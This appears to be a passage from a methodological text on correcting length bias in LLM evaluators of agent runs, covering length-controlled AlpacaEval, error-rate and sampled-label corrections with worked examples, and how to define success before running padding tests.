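A benchmark can try to remove the influence of length from its scores instead of testing the evaluator. Dubois and colleagues' length-controlled AlpacaEval (2024) is the best-known example. AlpacaEval scores a chat model by how often an evaluator prefers its answers to those of a baseline model. Dubois and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts this preference from the model, the instruction and the difference in length between the two answers. They then calculated what the score would be if both answers were the same length.

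The regression has no independent measure of quality, so it cannot separate a bias towards length from a real advantage of longer answers. Applying it to agents would be riskier because their long runs often fail when the tasks are hard or the agent has made mistakes. A correction based only on verdicts and length would count some of those genuine failures as bias.

Later methods use a sample of runs with true labels. One estimates the evaluator's error rates on labelled runs and uses them to correct its pass rate on new ones:

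true success rate = (pass rate − false-pass rate) / (1 − false-failure rate − false-pass rate)

Suppose an evaluator passes 50% of all runs, and is known to pass 20% of unsuccessful runs and fail 10% of successful ones. The corrected success rate is (0.50 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20 − 0.10), or 43%. This correction works only if the error rates are the same for the new runs. When Li used error rates from one version of a coding agent to correct the score of the next, the average error in the comparison between versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

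It is safer to label a random sample of the runs being scored. Ameur and colleagues recommend a method whose simplest version is

corrected rate = pass rate + average of (true outcome − verdict) in the sample

Suppose an evaluator passes 60% of 1,000 runs. People label 120 runs drawn at random and find 18 false passes and six false failures. The average correction is (6 − 18)/120 = −0.10, so the corrected success rate is 50%. This correction is valid whether or not length caused the mistakes, because a random sample represents long and short runs in their true proportions. The corrected rate has a standard error of about four percentage points.

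In Ameur and colleagues' simulations, labelling a random 12% of runs gave an average error of about two percentage points. When the evaluator's verdicts were instead corrected for each type of run, using error rates from a separate labelled collection, the average error was 19 points with 600 labels and eight with 4,800. But the evaluator may add little once the labels exist. In Li's comparisons of coding-agent versions, adding the evaluator's verdicts to labels for 80 tasks narrowed the confidence interval by only 5%.

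### When length is part of the grade

Sometimes a verdict should depend on length or on the order of the steps. A company may want refunds resolved in a few messages, and a maintenance procedure may require a safety check before a repair. In these cases, the evaluator should mark down runs that are too long or out of order. The auditor has to state what the grade should measure before testing for bias, because the true outcome Y depends on that definition.

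If only the result counts, adding redundant steps to a run should not change the evaluator's verdict. If success means finishing within 30 steps, the evaluator should reject a 40-step run even if its result is correct. If the scoring rule deducts a fixed number of points for each step, ten redundant steps should lower the score by ten times that number. A larger drop shows a bias against long runs, and a smaller drop shows a bias in their favour.

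AssetOpsBench's evaluator grades process as well as results by comparing each run with a description that can include required steps. One task is to forecast a chiller's energy use. The agent should find the right sensor, retrieve the data, attempt the analysis and report that a forecast is impossible because the chiller was switched off. An agent that guesses this conclusion immediately skips required work, so an evaluator can legitimately favour a longer run that includes it. A padding test for this benchmark should keep all the required steps in order and add only steps that contribute nothing.

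If a test doesn't define success, an evaluator can look biased when it is only applying a different standard. In Li's customer-service data, one evaluator reversed a nine-point difference between two agents because it penalised a procedural habit that the benchmark's database check ignored. The evaluator was wrong if only the final database matters. But it had also read the company's policy, so the penalty may have been reasonable if success includes following procedure.

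Wang and colleagues avoid some of this ambiguity by telling their evaluator to judge whether the agent achieved the goal, "not the path taken", and to ignore actions after completion unless they undo the result. A padding test can check whether the evaluator follows these instructions.

Benchmarks that assess both process and result can grade them separately. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) does this, and its evaluator agreed with human judgments on 96% of 941 decisions about one agent's runs. The small number of disagreements, about 34, limits how large an overall length bias could be, but it is too small to compare long and short runs precisely. Separate grades also show which parts of the process an evaluator can judge. The language models in *To Jev or Not to Jev* that reliably recognised needless repetition were poor at detecting unintended side effects, with F1 scores of 27–34%.
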